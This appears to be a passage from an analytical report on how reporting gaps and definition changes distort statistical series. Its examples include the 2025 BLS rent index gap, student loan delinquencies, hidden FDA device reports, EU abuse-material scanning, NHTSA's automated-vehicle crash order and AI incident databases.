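
For most goods and services, the last price was from September. That error lasted only until November, when staff collected new prices and compared them with the copied ones, so the November index included two months of price changes. The error in rents lasted much longer because BLS surveys rents differently.

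### Filling in the missing rents

BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel twice a year. One panel has its turn in January and July, the next in February and August, and so on. Each month BLS compares that month's panel with the same homes six months earlier. The sixth root of the ratio gives an average monthly change:

index this month = index last month × (rent now / rent six months ago)^(1/6)

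Suppose all rents rise by 0.3 percent a month, leaving aside BLS's adjustment for the ageing of homes. Over six months, a panel's rents grow by a factor of 1.003⁶. The sixth root of that is 1.003, so the index correctly rises by 0.3 percent.

The panel due in October 2025 was last surveyed in April. When BLS copied the April rents into October, the ratio of October to April rents became 1, and so did its sixth root, which gives the monthly change. The October index therefore matched September's, as if rents had not changed.

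In November BLS surveyed the next panel as usual and compared it with May. The monthly change was right again, but BLS applied it to an October index that was one month's growth too low. The same happened each month until March 2026.

In April 2026, BLS surveyed the October panel and compared its new rents with the "October" rents, which were really from April 2025. The ratio covered 12 months of growth instead of six, so its sixth root was 1.003², or about 1.006. The index rose by 0.6 percent, twice the true monthly rate, and returned to the correct level.

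| Month | True index | Published index | Published monthly change | Published 12-month change (true rate 3.66%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.3% | 3.66% |
| October 2025 | 100.30 | 100.00 | 0.0% | 3.35% |
| November 2025 | 100.60 | 100.30 | 0.3% | 3.35% |
| March 2026 | 101.81 | 101.51 | 0.3% | 3.35% |
| April 2026 | 102.12 | 102.12 | 0.6% | 3.66% |
| November 2026 | 104.28 | 104.28 | 0.3% | 3.97% |

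The real figures followed this pattern, with the rent index at 438.212 in both September and October. Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, told Fortune (2025) that the resulting inflation figure was "wacky" because housing makes up such a large part of the overall price index.

In a May 2026 research article, BLS tested what other methods would have given. The simplest copied November's change into October, and another averaged the changes in September and November. A third used the average change in the October panel since April 2021. The last randomly assigned each home a rise, a fall or no change in line with past patterns, and BLS ran it with and without an adjustment for the ageing of homes.

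| Method | Rent change in October 2025 | 12-month rent inflation, March 2026 | 12-month rent inflation, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy April's rents (published) | 0% | 2.56% | 2.79% |
| Copy November's change | 0.24% | 2.81% | 2.81% |
| Average September and November | 0.26% | 2.83% | 2.80% |
| Average of the panel's changes since 2021 | 0.44% | 3.01% | 2.79% |
| Random assignment, no ageing adjustment | 0.49% | 3.06% | 2.79% |
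| Random assignment, with ageing adjustment | 0.53% | 3.11% | 2.79% |

All the alternative methods give higher inflation than the published figure, so the published figure is clearly too low, but the size of the error depends on the method. Methods that use neighbouring months put 12-month rent inflation in March about a quarter of a point higher than published, and those that use the panel's history put it about half a point higher. BLS notes that this history includes years of high rent inflation, which makes the larger corrections less convincing for late 2025. For owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, the published rate was 0.28 to 0.61 points too low.

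BLS called an October without price changes "an unlikely economic reality". It defends the method by arguing that a last-minute change could have looked like manipulation, that its computer systems could not run an untested alternative in time, and that a change of that size would have required public comment. These are good reasons for an agency that depends on public trust. BLS also objects that averaging September and November is slow because it requires November's data. That objection is weaker here because BLS published no October release and had November's data by the time it calculated the missing month.

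### The correction and its echo

Housing costs make up about 35 percent of the index. Haver Analytics' *On May 12, Don't Forget the Correction of Understated Shelter Costs* estimated that the index's figure for them was about 0.3 percent too low, which made the overall index and its 12-month change about 0.1 percent too low. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) also put the understatement of annual inflation at around 0.1 points. Analysts pay attention to differences that small. In October 2026, for instance, forecasters expected prices to rise by 0.3 percent and treated a rise of 0.4 percent as news.

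The correction in April produced an error in the other direction. Housing costs rose 0.6 percent that month, double March's pace, according to Continuum Economics' *U.S. April CPI*. Hotel prices contributed, but Continuum Economics attributed part of the rise to the missing October data. A reader unaware of the shutdown might have concluded that rents had started rising faster in the spring, when part of that increase happened the previous year.

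The error in the level of the index ended in April 2026, and the 12-month rate was also free of it for a time. But the gap also affects comparisons a year later. Cameron's *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026) reported that the October 2026 release had no annual rate because BLS had no overall index for October 2025. Annual comparisons resume with the November figures, due on 10 December 2026 (The Rational Moderate, *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year*, 2026). Those figures will compare a correct rent index with one that was too low, so annual inflation should appear about 0.1 points too high. The economist Joel Prakken calculates that the problem will affect the 12-month rate until April 2027.

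Users have also filled in the missing month in different ways. For its seasonal adjustment, BLS used the geometric mean of the September and November indexes instead of September's value, and it left October out of its 2025 annual average. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland used its own forecasting model (*Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI*, 2025). *Inflation Guy’s CPI Summary (October 2026)* offered readers a choice between 11-month changes, 13-month changes and an estimated value for October 2025. Two analysts can therefore quote different annual rates for October 2026 without either making a mistake.

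The shutdown also interrupted the survey of household spending that BLS uses to weight products in the index. The Census Bureau, which conducts the survey, collected nothing in October and November 2025 and resumed on 5 December, according to BLS. One part of the survey asks people about their spending over three months, so later interviews could still cover some of the gap. The other part has people keep a two-week spending diary, which they cannot do for weeks that have passed. BLS plans to next update the weights in February 2027, more than a year after the shutdown ended.

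### Late and missing data in AI records

The rent index returned to its correct level because a home's rent in April includes every increase since the last survey. But if nobody records October's AI incidents, complete counts for November and later months add nothing to October's total. The gap stays until somebody finds the old incidents or fills it with an estimate.

Suppose a database records 100 AI incidents in July, 110 in August and 120 in September. Nobody collects incidents in October, and the database records 140 in November. Copying September's figure gives 120 for October, so growth seems to stop for a month and then speed up. Averaging September and November gives 130 and a smooth line, which hides the gap in collection. If software treats the blank as zero, incidents seem to fall to zero in October and jump to 140 in November.

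The choice also affects the next year's growth rate. If the database records 260 incidents the following October, annual growth is 117 percent with the copied figure and 100 percent with the average. With a zero, the rate can't be calculated. If the October reports had merely been late, an analyst could have assigned each one to its event date and avoided the choice.

Whether a report is late or lost often depends on whether anyone kept the data. Tesla could search its older data for crashes because at least some of it still existed. Other crashes may leave no data with the company. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators pointed out that when a crash destroys a car's communication system, Tesla's automated reporting receives nothing. They wrote that this had reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Such a crash can still enter the record through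 a police report, a lawsuit or the press, but only if someone outside the company connects it with the driving software.

Crashes that go missing in this way are likely to be worse than average, which makes them harder to estimate than the missing rents. The shutdown stopped the survey of every home in the October panel, cheap or expensive, so BLS could reasonably assume that the missing rents had followed much the same pattern as other rents. An analyst who filled a gap in Tesla's record with typical recorded crashes would probably understate the severity, even if the number of crashes was right.

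Sometimes nobody knows which incidents are missing. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation of how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software copes with poor visibility. During the investigation, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting of relevant crashes for parts of the period. Unless Tesla can find those crashes in data it still holds, the count for the affected months will stay too low, and comparing them with later, better-recorded months will make the software seem to have become more dangerous.

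## Problems that build up while reporting is suspended

Governments sometimes deliberately interrupt reporting of a problem, by lifting the duty to report it or by letting the legal permission to look for it expire. The problem continues, so the count jumps when reporting resumes, and readers have to work out how much of the jump comes from cases that built up during the gap. The answer depends heavily on what somebody kept recording during that time, as the examples of US student loans, medical device injuries and child abuse material on messaging services show.

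### Missed student loan payments

In 2020, the US government paused payments on federal student loans because of the pandemic. The pause lasted 43 months, through September 2023. For another year, borrowers owed payments, but the Department of Education did not report missed ones to credit bureaus. According to the New York Fed's *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), missed payments reappeared on credit reports in the first quarter of 2025, and the share of student debt at least 90 days late rose from below 1 percent to nearly 8 percent in that quarter.

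The New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, calculates this share from a large sample of credit reports. Just before the pause, it put the share at 10.8 percent (New York Fed, 2020). The table shows the share from then on. The readings for 2025 come from Click2Houston's *Household debt rises again driven by mortgages and credit cards* (2025) and KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025*, and those for the first half of 2026 come from the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026). The latest reading, for the end of September 2026, comes from Farrington's *New York Fed* (2026).

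The last column shows the share of debt that became 90 days late over the preceding four quarters. According to the New York Fed, that share was 8.87 percent in early 2020, and the pause had cut it to 2.76 percent by the end of the year.

| Quarter | Student debt at least 90 days late or in default | Debt that newly became 90 days late, past four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 10.8% | 8.87% |
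| Q4 2024 | below 1% | 0.70% |
| Q1 2025 | 7.8% | – |
| Q2 2025 | – | 12.88% |
| Q3 2025 | 9.4% | 14.26% |
| Q4 2025 | 9.6% | 16.19% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3% | – |
| Q2 2026 | 10.6% | 7.83% |
| Q3 2026 | 10.9% | 7.72% |

The share of debt that is late shows a level shift, returning almost exactly to where it was before the pause. The flow of debt into delinquency shows a temporary spike, which peaked at 16.19 percent at the end of 2025 and fell to 7.83 percent by the middle of 2026, according to the New York Fed.

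Most of that fall happened because the backlog from early 2025 dropped out of the four-quarter total. The total for 2024 was only 0.70 percent, so at least 12.2 of the 12.88 points in the second quarter of 2025 came from the first half of that year. That leaves at most 4.0 points for the second half of 2025, and the first half of 2026 must have added at least 3.8 to bring the total to 7.83. Since mid-2025, debt has become seriously late at a fairly steady pace of about 4 points every six months. Farrington's headline that fewer borrowers are falling behind is correct for the yearly totals, but it could easily suggest that borrowers' finances improved during 2026.

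### Old trouble and new trouble

The low counts of missed payments between 2020 and 2024 had two causes. During the payment pause, borrowers with federal loans had no payments due, so they could not miss any, and a count near zero was correct. During the 12-month on-ramp, they could miss payments again, but new missed payments were not reported.

The government also marked late student loans as current in 2020 and did the same for loans in default in late 2022, according to the New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025). Among borrowers who had been late in 2019, the first change raised the median credit score from 501 to 575 within a year.

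The Department of Education kept its own payment data during the on-ramp, so it still knew which borrowers were late. The New York Fed combined those data with credit reports to estimate a "shadow delinquency rate", the share of student debt more than 30 days late whether or not credit reports showed it as late. This rate was near 14 percent throughout 2019 and reached 15.6 percent at the end of September 2024, when 9.7 million borrowers were behind. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had already counted 9.7 million past-due borrowers in January 2024. Most of the delinquencies that appeared on credit reports in 2025 were therefore at least several months old.

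The shadow rate was a useful warning but an imprecise forecast. In March 2025, the New York Fed used it to predict that the credit scores of more than nine million borrowers would fall sharply in the first half of the year. About 5.6 million became newly delinquent on their credit reports in the first quarter. Some of the others may have caught up, and some were probably not yet 90 days late. The shadow rate also has a false break in the spring of 2024, when it dropped because the department, during the on-ramp, reset loans to current once they were more than 90 days late.

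If the 2019 rate was normal, 14 percent of student debt would have been late anyway, so about nine tenths of the 15.6 percent was ordinary and 1.6 points were extra. The CFPB (2024), the US consumer finance regulator, found a similar gap by counting borrowers instead of dollars. About 30 percent missed a payment in April 2024, compared with 27 percent in February 2020. Both measures were about 11 percent above their old level.

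The end of payment relief probably caused much of this excess. According to the CFPB, 28 million borrowers returned to repayment at once, and 47 percent of those entering repayment for the first time were not actively repaying. The on-ramp may have added to the excess, since missed payments did not hurt borrowers' credit scores. These figures cannot separate the two effects or rule out that borrowers were worse off than in 2019.

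The people in trouble may also have changed, even if the total returns to its normal level. A federal student loan goes into default after 270 days of missed payments, so new defaults began to appear only in late 2025. The New York Fed's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) estimates that 3.6 million borrowers defaulted over the next two quarters. Only about one in four of them had been late or in default in 2019, and nearly half had no loan or no payment due at that time.

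The new defaulters were also 2.5 years older on average than those of 2018 and 2019. The pause alone could have caused this, because someone who would have defaulted in 2021 might now default in 2025, four years older. But the New York Fed found more borrowers over 50 than such a delay would explain, and concluded that older borrowers really were struggling more.

Total defaults can also include many from before the pause. *Student Loan Defaults Nearly Doubled In A Year* (Farrington, 2026) reports a record 9.8 million people in default in the latest federal data. About 5.3 million borrowers were already in default in early 2025, before the first new defaults, so unless many of them have since recovered, more than half of the record total dates from before the pause. Credit reports can't be used to check this, because bureaus remove a default after seven years. By early 2025, only about 1.7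 million of the 5.3 million still had the defaulted loan on their reports.

Another jump in defaults may follow. About 7 million student loan borrowers were enrolled in SAVE, a repayment plan that litigation stopped, and very few of them have started paying again. Those who pay nothing will default nine months after their payments come due. The New York Fed expects this jump to be smaller than the first.

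### Device injuries outside the public database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept receiving injury reports throughout its reporting gap, but the public could not see most of them. According to Medical Device Network, the alternative summary reporting programme let makers of medical devices send the FDA private quarterly spreadsheets of common problems instead of filing each one in MAUDE, the agency's public database. A maker could therefore report an injury on time without adding to the public count.

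The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and that June released more than 6 million of the hidden reports that device makers had filed over about two decades, according to *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The consortium had been investigating the programme since 2018.

For example, the FDA had received more than 350,000 reports about breast implants since 2009, over 20 times as many as its public database contained in late 2018, according to ICIJ's *FDA kept hundreds of thousands of breast implant incidents hidden from public*, which implies a public count of about 17,500. A patient named Cook told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Medical Xpress (2018), "It looked like these devices had become safer, but they hadn't". Madris Tomes, a former FDA employee who analyses device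 reports, said the agency had cited the small number of reports when patients raised concerns.

In May 2019, Abernethy and Shuren, two senior FDA officials, announced the end of summary reporting for breast implants. By 2026, the public database contained 574,586 injury reports about the implants, according to MedDeviceGuide (2026), an industry guide. That is more than 30 times the count in late 2018.

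How much of this increase comes from new reports depends on whether anyone copied the old ones into the public database. If all 350,000 are in it, about 225,000 reports are new, or roughly 30,000 a year. If none of the hidden ones are, about 557,000 are new, or roughly 74,000 a year. Before 2019, the FDA was receiving about 35,000 a year, so the change in annual reports could be anywhere from a slight fall to a doubling. A chart of the public database would show a very large rise either way. These figures are rough because ICIJ counted all incident reports, while MedDeviceGuide counted only injuries.

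A doubling of reports would not prove that implants were injuring more women. In 2019, Allergan recalled its textured implants because of a link to a rare lymphoma, and the publicity probably led more patients and doctors to report problems. MedDeviceGuide also notes that the database counts reports without confirming that the device caused the injury.

Reports of the lymphoma provide a partial check. According to FDAnews' *FDA Flags New Transparency Effort for Breast Implant Devices* (2019), the FDA never allowed summary reports for unusual events, including this lymphoma. Makers had to file those cases individually before and after 2019, so the end of the programme should not have caused a jump in lymphoma reports. But the FDA knew of only 1,380 cases by mid-2024, too few and too unusual to represent the common complications in the spreadsheets.

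### Messages that nobody scanned

Missing records are harder to recover when nobody collected them. Some email and messaging platforms scan for child sexual abuse material, for instance by comparing images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. In December 2020, EU privacy rules made it unclear whether this scanning was legal, and some platforms stopped.

Platforms send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) records a fall of about 58 percent in reports for EU countries, which lasted until the EU passed a temporary exemption from the privacy rules in 2021. *EU Failure on Child Safety*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), gives the same percentage but describes it as a fall over 18 weeks. The IWF, a British charity that campaigns for scanning, argues that less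 detection caused the fall, not less abuse. It has an interest in that conclusion, but there is no obvious reason for abuse to have more than halved just as platforms stopped looking for it.

A second legal gap opened in 2026. The European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and it expired after 3 April. The EU restored it on 31 July. It now runs until April 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

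The second gap, in 2026, probably had a smaller effect than the first. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning*, reported that this exposed them to a greater risk of legal challenges. Other platforms may have stopped scanning. No count of reports for this gap appears to be public yet.

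Even a large fall in reports during the gap could be hard to see in the half-year totals that NCMEC publishes. The gap covered 88 of the 181 days in the first half of 2026 and 30 of the 184 in the second. If reports fell by 58 percent throughout the gap, the totals would be only about 28 and 9 percent lower than otherwise. An analyst who didn't know about the gap might see a modest decline and a partial recovery.

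Reports from before April and after July may also differ in scope. The renewed exemption does not cover encrypted messaging, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). This could lower the count if some platforms had been scanning encrypted messages, but will otherwise make little difference.

When a platform starts scanning again, it finds material sent during the gap only if it goes back through stored messages or somebody shares the material again, so those reports are mostly lost rather than delayed. The gap can also reduce later detection. As the IWF explains, the lists of fingerprints grow when platforms find unfamiliar images and analysts confirm that they show abuse. An image that nobody finds during the gap is not added to the list, so later copies are harder to detect. Some victims may also suffer longer because the police receive no lead.

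The IWF's figures are another series to compare with NCMEC's. Its analysts confirmed abuse material in 312,030 reports in 2025, 7 percent more than in 2024. If that count held steady while reports from EU messaging platforms halved, a change in detection would be a likelier explanation for the drop than a fall in abuse. But the IWF acts mostly on webpages, so abuse in private messages could follow a different trend.

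A better check would be the number of messages each platform scanned. The exemption required platforms and EU countries to supply statistics, which the European Commission uses to assess how the law works. The same law contained both this duty and the permission to scan, so both probably lapsed in April 2026.

### How much of each jump was old

| | Old trouble in the jump | New trouble | Record needed to separate them |
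|---|---|---|---|
| Student loans | Most of it, since 9.7 million borrowers were already late in September 2024 | About 4 points of debt every six months since mid-2025 | Each borrower's payment status by month, without resets |
| Breast implants | Up to 350,000 reports | Between about 225,000 and 557,000 reports | The date of each injury, and a label on reports copied from the spreadsheets |
| EU messages | Probably very little, because platforms did not collect it | Unknown, because the amount of scanning also changed | The number of messages each platform scanned, by month |

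The student loan estimate is the most reliable because the Department of Education kept recording missed payments and published enough data for outsiders to calculate the shadow rate. The FDA also had the old reports, so it could probably narrow the range for breast implants considerably by publishing both kinds of report in one series by date. No agency can do this for EU messages, because the missing reports were never made.

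The same difference would matter for AI incidents. Suppose an AI company finds 100 harmful incidents a month by scanning chatbot conversations. If a regulator suspends the duty to report for four months but the company keeps scanning, its internal log will contain all 400 incidents with their dates. If a privacy ruling stops the scanning instead, the number of incidents the company can find later depends on how long it keeps conversations. If it stores them for a year and has permission to search them, it could still find all 400. If it deletes them after 30 days, it could find only about 100, and the other 300 would be permanently missing from the series.

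## Changes in what counts as a reportable incident

A regulator or editor can also cause a break in a count by changing which events qualify, even if reporting never pauses. The most important example for AI is the US order on automated vehicle crashes, which changed on 16 June 2025.

### The crash reporting order before and after June 2025

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021. It covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving, as in a Waymo robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which control steering and speed together but require a human to pay attention throughout. The companies named in the order, currently 106, must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

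Under the old rules, a company had to report every crash of an automated driving system that caused any property damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) still requires a report if the crash involves a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Other crashes must be reported only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. Companies therefore no longer have to report minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one.

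The criteria for crashes involving driver assistance also became narrower. A tow-away alone no longer makes such a crash reportable. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), the old order also covered any crash that "involved" a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, whereas the new order requires that a vehicle struck that person.

Other changes affect the paperwork more than the scope. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, only one now has to report a crash, unless another has materially different information. The deadline for reporting the most serious crashes went from one day to five, and reports of less serious ones are due by the middle of the following month. Companies update a report only when they learn something new and no longer file a monthly statement when they have nothing to report.

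NHTSA also changed how it publishes the data. Its web page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, offers one set of files for reports since 16 June 2025 and keeps the older ones in an archive. The charts now sort crashes by the system that was on, rather than the system the vehicle was equipped with, and leave out crashes for which the company reported the active system as unknown.

| Change | Number of reports | Number of distinct crashes |
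|---|---|---|
| Minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated vehicle are exempt | Falls | Falls |
| A tow-away alone no longer counts for driver assistance | Falls | Falls |
| One company reports each crash | Falls | No change |
| Updates only when there is new information | Falls | No change |
| Deadline of five days instead of one | Some reports arrive a few days later | No change by event date |
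| Charts sort by the system that was on | No change | Some crashes switch charts or disappear from them |

### Fewer reports or fewer crashes

Duplicates made up a large part of the old record. General Motors and its robotaxi company Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes. Waymo and Transdev, the contractor that handles Waymo's test drivers, both reported crashes during supervised tests. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reduced 1,692 records from July 2021 through December 2024 to 977 separate incidents. A chart of records could therefore have fallen by 42 percent with no drop in crashes.

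Duplicates seem to have become much rarer since then. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) combined the files from before and after the amendment, up to August 2026. About 800 of the 3,773 filings were older versions or second reports of the same crash, only slightly more than the 715 that Teoh and colleagues had removed for the years to 2024. The comparison is rough because the studies cleaned the data differently. The amendment is only part of the explanation, since Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 and Transdev's duplicates came from supervised driving.

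The number of distinct crashes rose sharply despite the narrower rules. Jang counts 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024, or about 20 a month, and 1,622 from January 2025 to August 2026, or about 81 a month. Robotaxi fleets grew quickly over the same period. Readers can therefore miss a change in definition when the series is rising, because there is no drop to make them suspect a break.

Jang splits the data at the end of 2024 rather than at the amendment, and other published counts don't supply the missing figure for crashes under the new rules. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) counted 1,477 crashes in the archived file, which ends in June 2025. Subtracting that from Jang's total would not give the figure, because the 1,477 excludes records with missing data and Jang's total excludes parking lots. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain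 Shift* (2026) found 648 crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, but it covered only Waymo in four metropolitan areas.

NHTSA's estimate of yearly paperwork fell 39 percent under the new rules, but the share of crashes that became exempt could be far from that figure. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) puts the yearly burden at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the old rules. Nearly half of that reduction, 5,639 hours, comes from whole categories of work that no longer exist. The rest reflects the narrower scope, but also fewer duplicates, more practised staff and better estimates.

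The agency also expects companies to report 5,425 automated driving crashes a year, more than five times the 1,021 that *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) took from NHTSA's data for 2025. For driver assistance, the agency expects 3,704 reports a year and says the number received under the new rules is consistent with that. It gives no comparable figure for the old rules.

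### How much the new threshold could remove

The older reports give a rough upper limit on the number of crashes that the new threshold exempts. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' accounts of the crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that 577 of the 736 crashes in their final sample would not have been reported. In 528 of those, or 72 percent of the sample, the automated vehicle was not the one that struck the other. The exempt share is probably well below 72 percent, since companies would still have to report some of those crashes. A scraped sensor can cost more than $1,000, and a light collision with a cyclist must be reported whatever the damage.

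Jang's data suggest a smaller effect. Up to 2024, 12.4 percent of reported crashes involved an airbag deployment or a definite injury. Subtracting the crashes up to 2024 from the full totals gives a share of 13.3 percent for the period since. If the amendment had removed half of all crashes from the reports, nearly all of them harmless, and nothing else had changed, the share should have roughly doubled after June 2025.

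Jang also used a language model to classify whether each crash was serious enough to report to the police. The share classified as definitely or possibly serious enough fell from 36 percent to 20 percent. Crashes may therefore have become milder while the rule removed some of the mildest from the data, with the two effects partly cancelling out. However, the classifications depend on how much companies write in their accounts, and the model missed some crashes because the account left out an injury or airbag deployment that the company had recorded elsewhere on the form.

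Even a moderate exemption matters when comparing 2024 with 2025. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 automated driving crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that miles driven more than tripled, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. They classed the trend as "Mitigating", their term for growing use with falling harm per unit of use.

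The amended rules applied for 199 days of 2025, or 54.5 percent of the year, and the calculation makes no allowance for them. If crashes were spread evenly over the year, the count under the old rules would have been

old-rule count = 1,021 / (1 − 0.545 × share exempt)

| Share of crashes exempt from 16 June | 2025 count under the old rules | Fall in crash rate since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (as published) | 1,021 | 42% |
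| 30% | 1,221 | 31% |
| 50% | 1,404 | 20% |
| 70% | 1,651 | 6% |

The rate falls in every row, but the size of the fall depends heavily on what share of crashes under the new rules were exempt from reporting, which nobody has measured. Fleets also grew during 2025, so more than 54.5 percent of the year's crashes probably came under the new rules. If two thirds did and 70 percent of those were exempt, the rate would have risen by about 9 percent. That combination is unlikely, given Jang's figures on injuries and airbags, so the rate probably fell. Still, Mengesha and colleagues treated the crash counts as accurate to within about 10 percent, and if even 30 percent of crashes under the new rules were exempt, the 2025 count would be 16 percent too low.

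### Trends above and below a threshold

Multiplying every count under the new rules by the same factor corrects for the change only if minor and serious crashes rise and fall together. Teoh and colleagues' data show that they don't always do so.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes in the final sample | 224 | 362 | +62% |
| Crashes that were definitely or possibly serious enough to report to the police | 67 | 61 | −9% |

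The rules stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but the mix of companies changed because Cruise stopped its driverless service. Cruise's crashes met the police standard 35 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for Waymo's. If a regulator had raised the threshold to the police standard at the start of 2024, the count would have dropped from 224 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. An analyst who scaled up the new figure by the 2023 ratio would have estimated about 204 crashes for 2024 instead of 362.

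Teoh and colleagues avoided the 2025 break by using only reports up to December 2024, all filed under the older rules. They then applied their own police standard to make the crashes comparable with those of human drivers. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. But when the study came out in July 2026, its newest crash was a year and a half old. Reading hundreds of accounts by hand is also slow, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

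Waymo, which needed a series that continued past June 2025, announced in release notes for its safety data that it would stop comparing its total of property damage and injury crashes with human drivers' totals (Waymo, 2025). The amended order treats a minor collision differently depending on who hit whom, and no human crash dataset has such a rule. Waymo kept its comparisons for injuries and airbag deployments, which it did not expect the amendment to affect.

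That expectation is sound for airbags, because every airbag deployment is reportable before and after the new order. It may be slightly optimistic for injuries, because under the new order's wording an injury makes a crash reportable only if someone dies or goes to hospital. If another car bumps a robotaxi, causes $500 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck, the company may have no duty to report it. Such cases are probably few, but they are the most likely to disappear from a count of all injuries.

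### The case for the narrower rules and the case against

NHTSA uses the reports to find safety defects. After reading thousands of them, it concluded that minor crashes were less likely to lead to an investigation and that duplicate reports sometimes caused confusion. In its view, dropping both leaves more time for serious crashes. The new threshold is also similar to the one in California and Texas, where drivers must report a crash to the police if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, so Teoh and colleagues expect it to make comparisons with human drivers easier.

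NHTSA describes the order as an early warning system that it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. But when commenters asked it to change the 30-second rule, it answered that a significant change could make trends hard to compare with earlier versions of the order. The same objection applies to the changes it had made the year before. NHTSA now plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and will reconsider the 30 seconds in the process, so the data series may break again.

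Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products and campaigns for safety, wanted NHTSA to keep the order but objected to the amendment. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), it criticised the end of tow-away reports for driver assistance and argued that NHTSA should have dealt with underreporting instead. Its main complaint, made in comments the next year, is that a manufacturer has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it (Consumer Reports, 2026). It cited two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other from federal investigators after a month.

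NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it includes information from any source, not only data sent by the car. The definition covers a company that ignores a customer's complaint, but not one that hears nothing because it never set up its cars to send crash data. Consumer Reports would require companies to report whatever they have the technical ability to detect.

NHTSA narrowed the set of crashes that qualify for reporting, while Consumer Reports is worried about qualifying crashes that go unreported. The amendment could be worthwhile on balance for defect investigators and still leave underreporting unchanged. Anyone reading a trend can adjust for the narrower scope more easily than for the share of crashes that manufacturers never hear about, because only the change in scope has a known date and a written rule.

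### Redrawn categories in AI databases

In December 2022, the AI Incident Database created a separate class, called "issues", for a backlog of submissions that described no actual event. McGregor and colleagues cite a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China and research on small alterations to street signs that can fool image recognition.

This change did not affect the incident count, because the material had not qualified as incidents before either. It matters when someone adds the two classes together, or compares incidents in the AI Incident Database with a total from the OECD's monitor that includes hazards. Many hazards would count as issues in the AI Incident Database, so they would not appear in its yearly totals.

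McGregor and colleagues also introduced variants, which can lower the incident count. A variant has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harm and involves the same AI system. They introduced variants because the number of incidents in the database had more than doubled that year, and the editors expected generative AI to make it grow much faster.

Suppose a chatbot gives 50 people the same dangerous medical advice. An editor might record 50 incidents if the database has no variants, but would record one incident and 49 variants if it does. If the chatbot's use then grows tenfold and 500 people receive the advice, the incident count with variants is still one. This count measures how many different failures have come to light, which is useful to engineers who want to prevent them. But it grows more slowly than the number of people harmed, and the gap is widest for the most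 popular products.

The way a definition is applied can also change while its wording stays the same. The OECD published its definitions of incidents and hazards in May 2024, and it uses two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, to sort news stories under them. If the OECD replaced either model, the new one might classify some stories differently, and the number of recorded incidents could change even if the news and the definitions did not.

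People can interpret the same written definition of an incident differently. Mengesha and colleagues asked three people to judge whether database entries matched a definition of injuries involving autonomous vehicles. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.56, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with the people was somewhat higher, at 0.69. The test was small, but it suggests that a new editor or a new model could change a count noticeably. The labels in MIT's tracker carry the same risk because a language model assigns them too.

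### Two health definitions that moved the count overnight

Disease surveillance shows how large these breaks can be. In January 1993, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention widened its definition of AIDS. Until then, a person with HIV counted as an AIDS case only after developing an illness on a set list. The new definition added three illnesses to the list and, more importantly, included anyone with HIV whose CD4 immune cell count had fallen below 200 per microlitre of blood.

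Health departments reported about 103,500 cases among adults and adolescents in 1993, more than double the roughly 49,100 reported in 1992. About 55,400 of the 1993 cases qualified through the new criteria. The other 48,100 met the old criteria, 2 percent fewer than in 1992.

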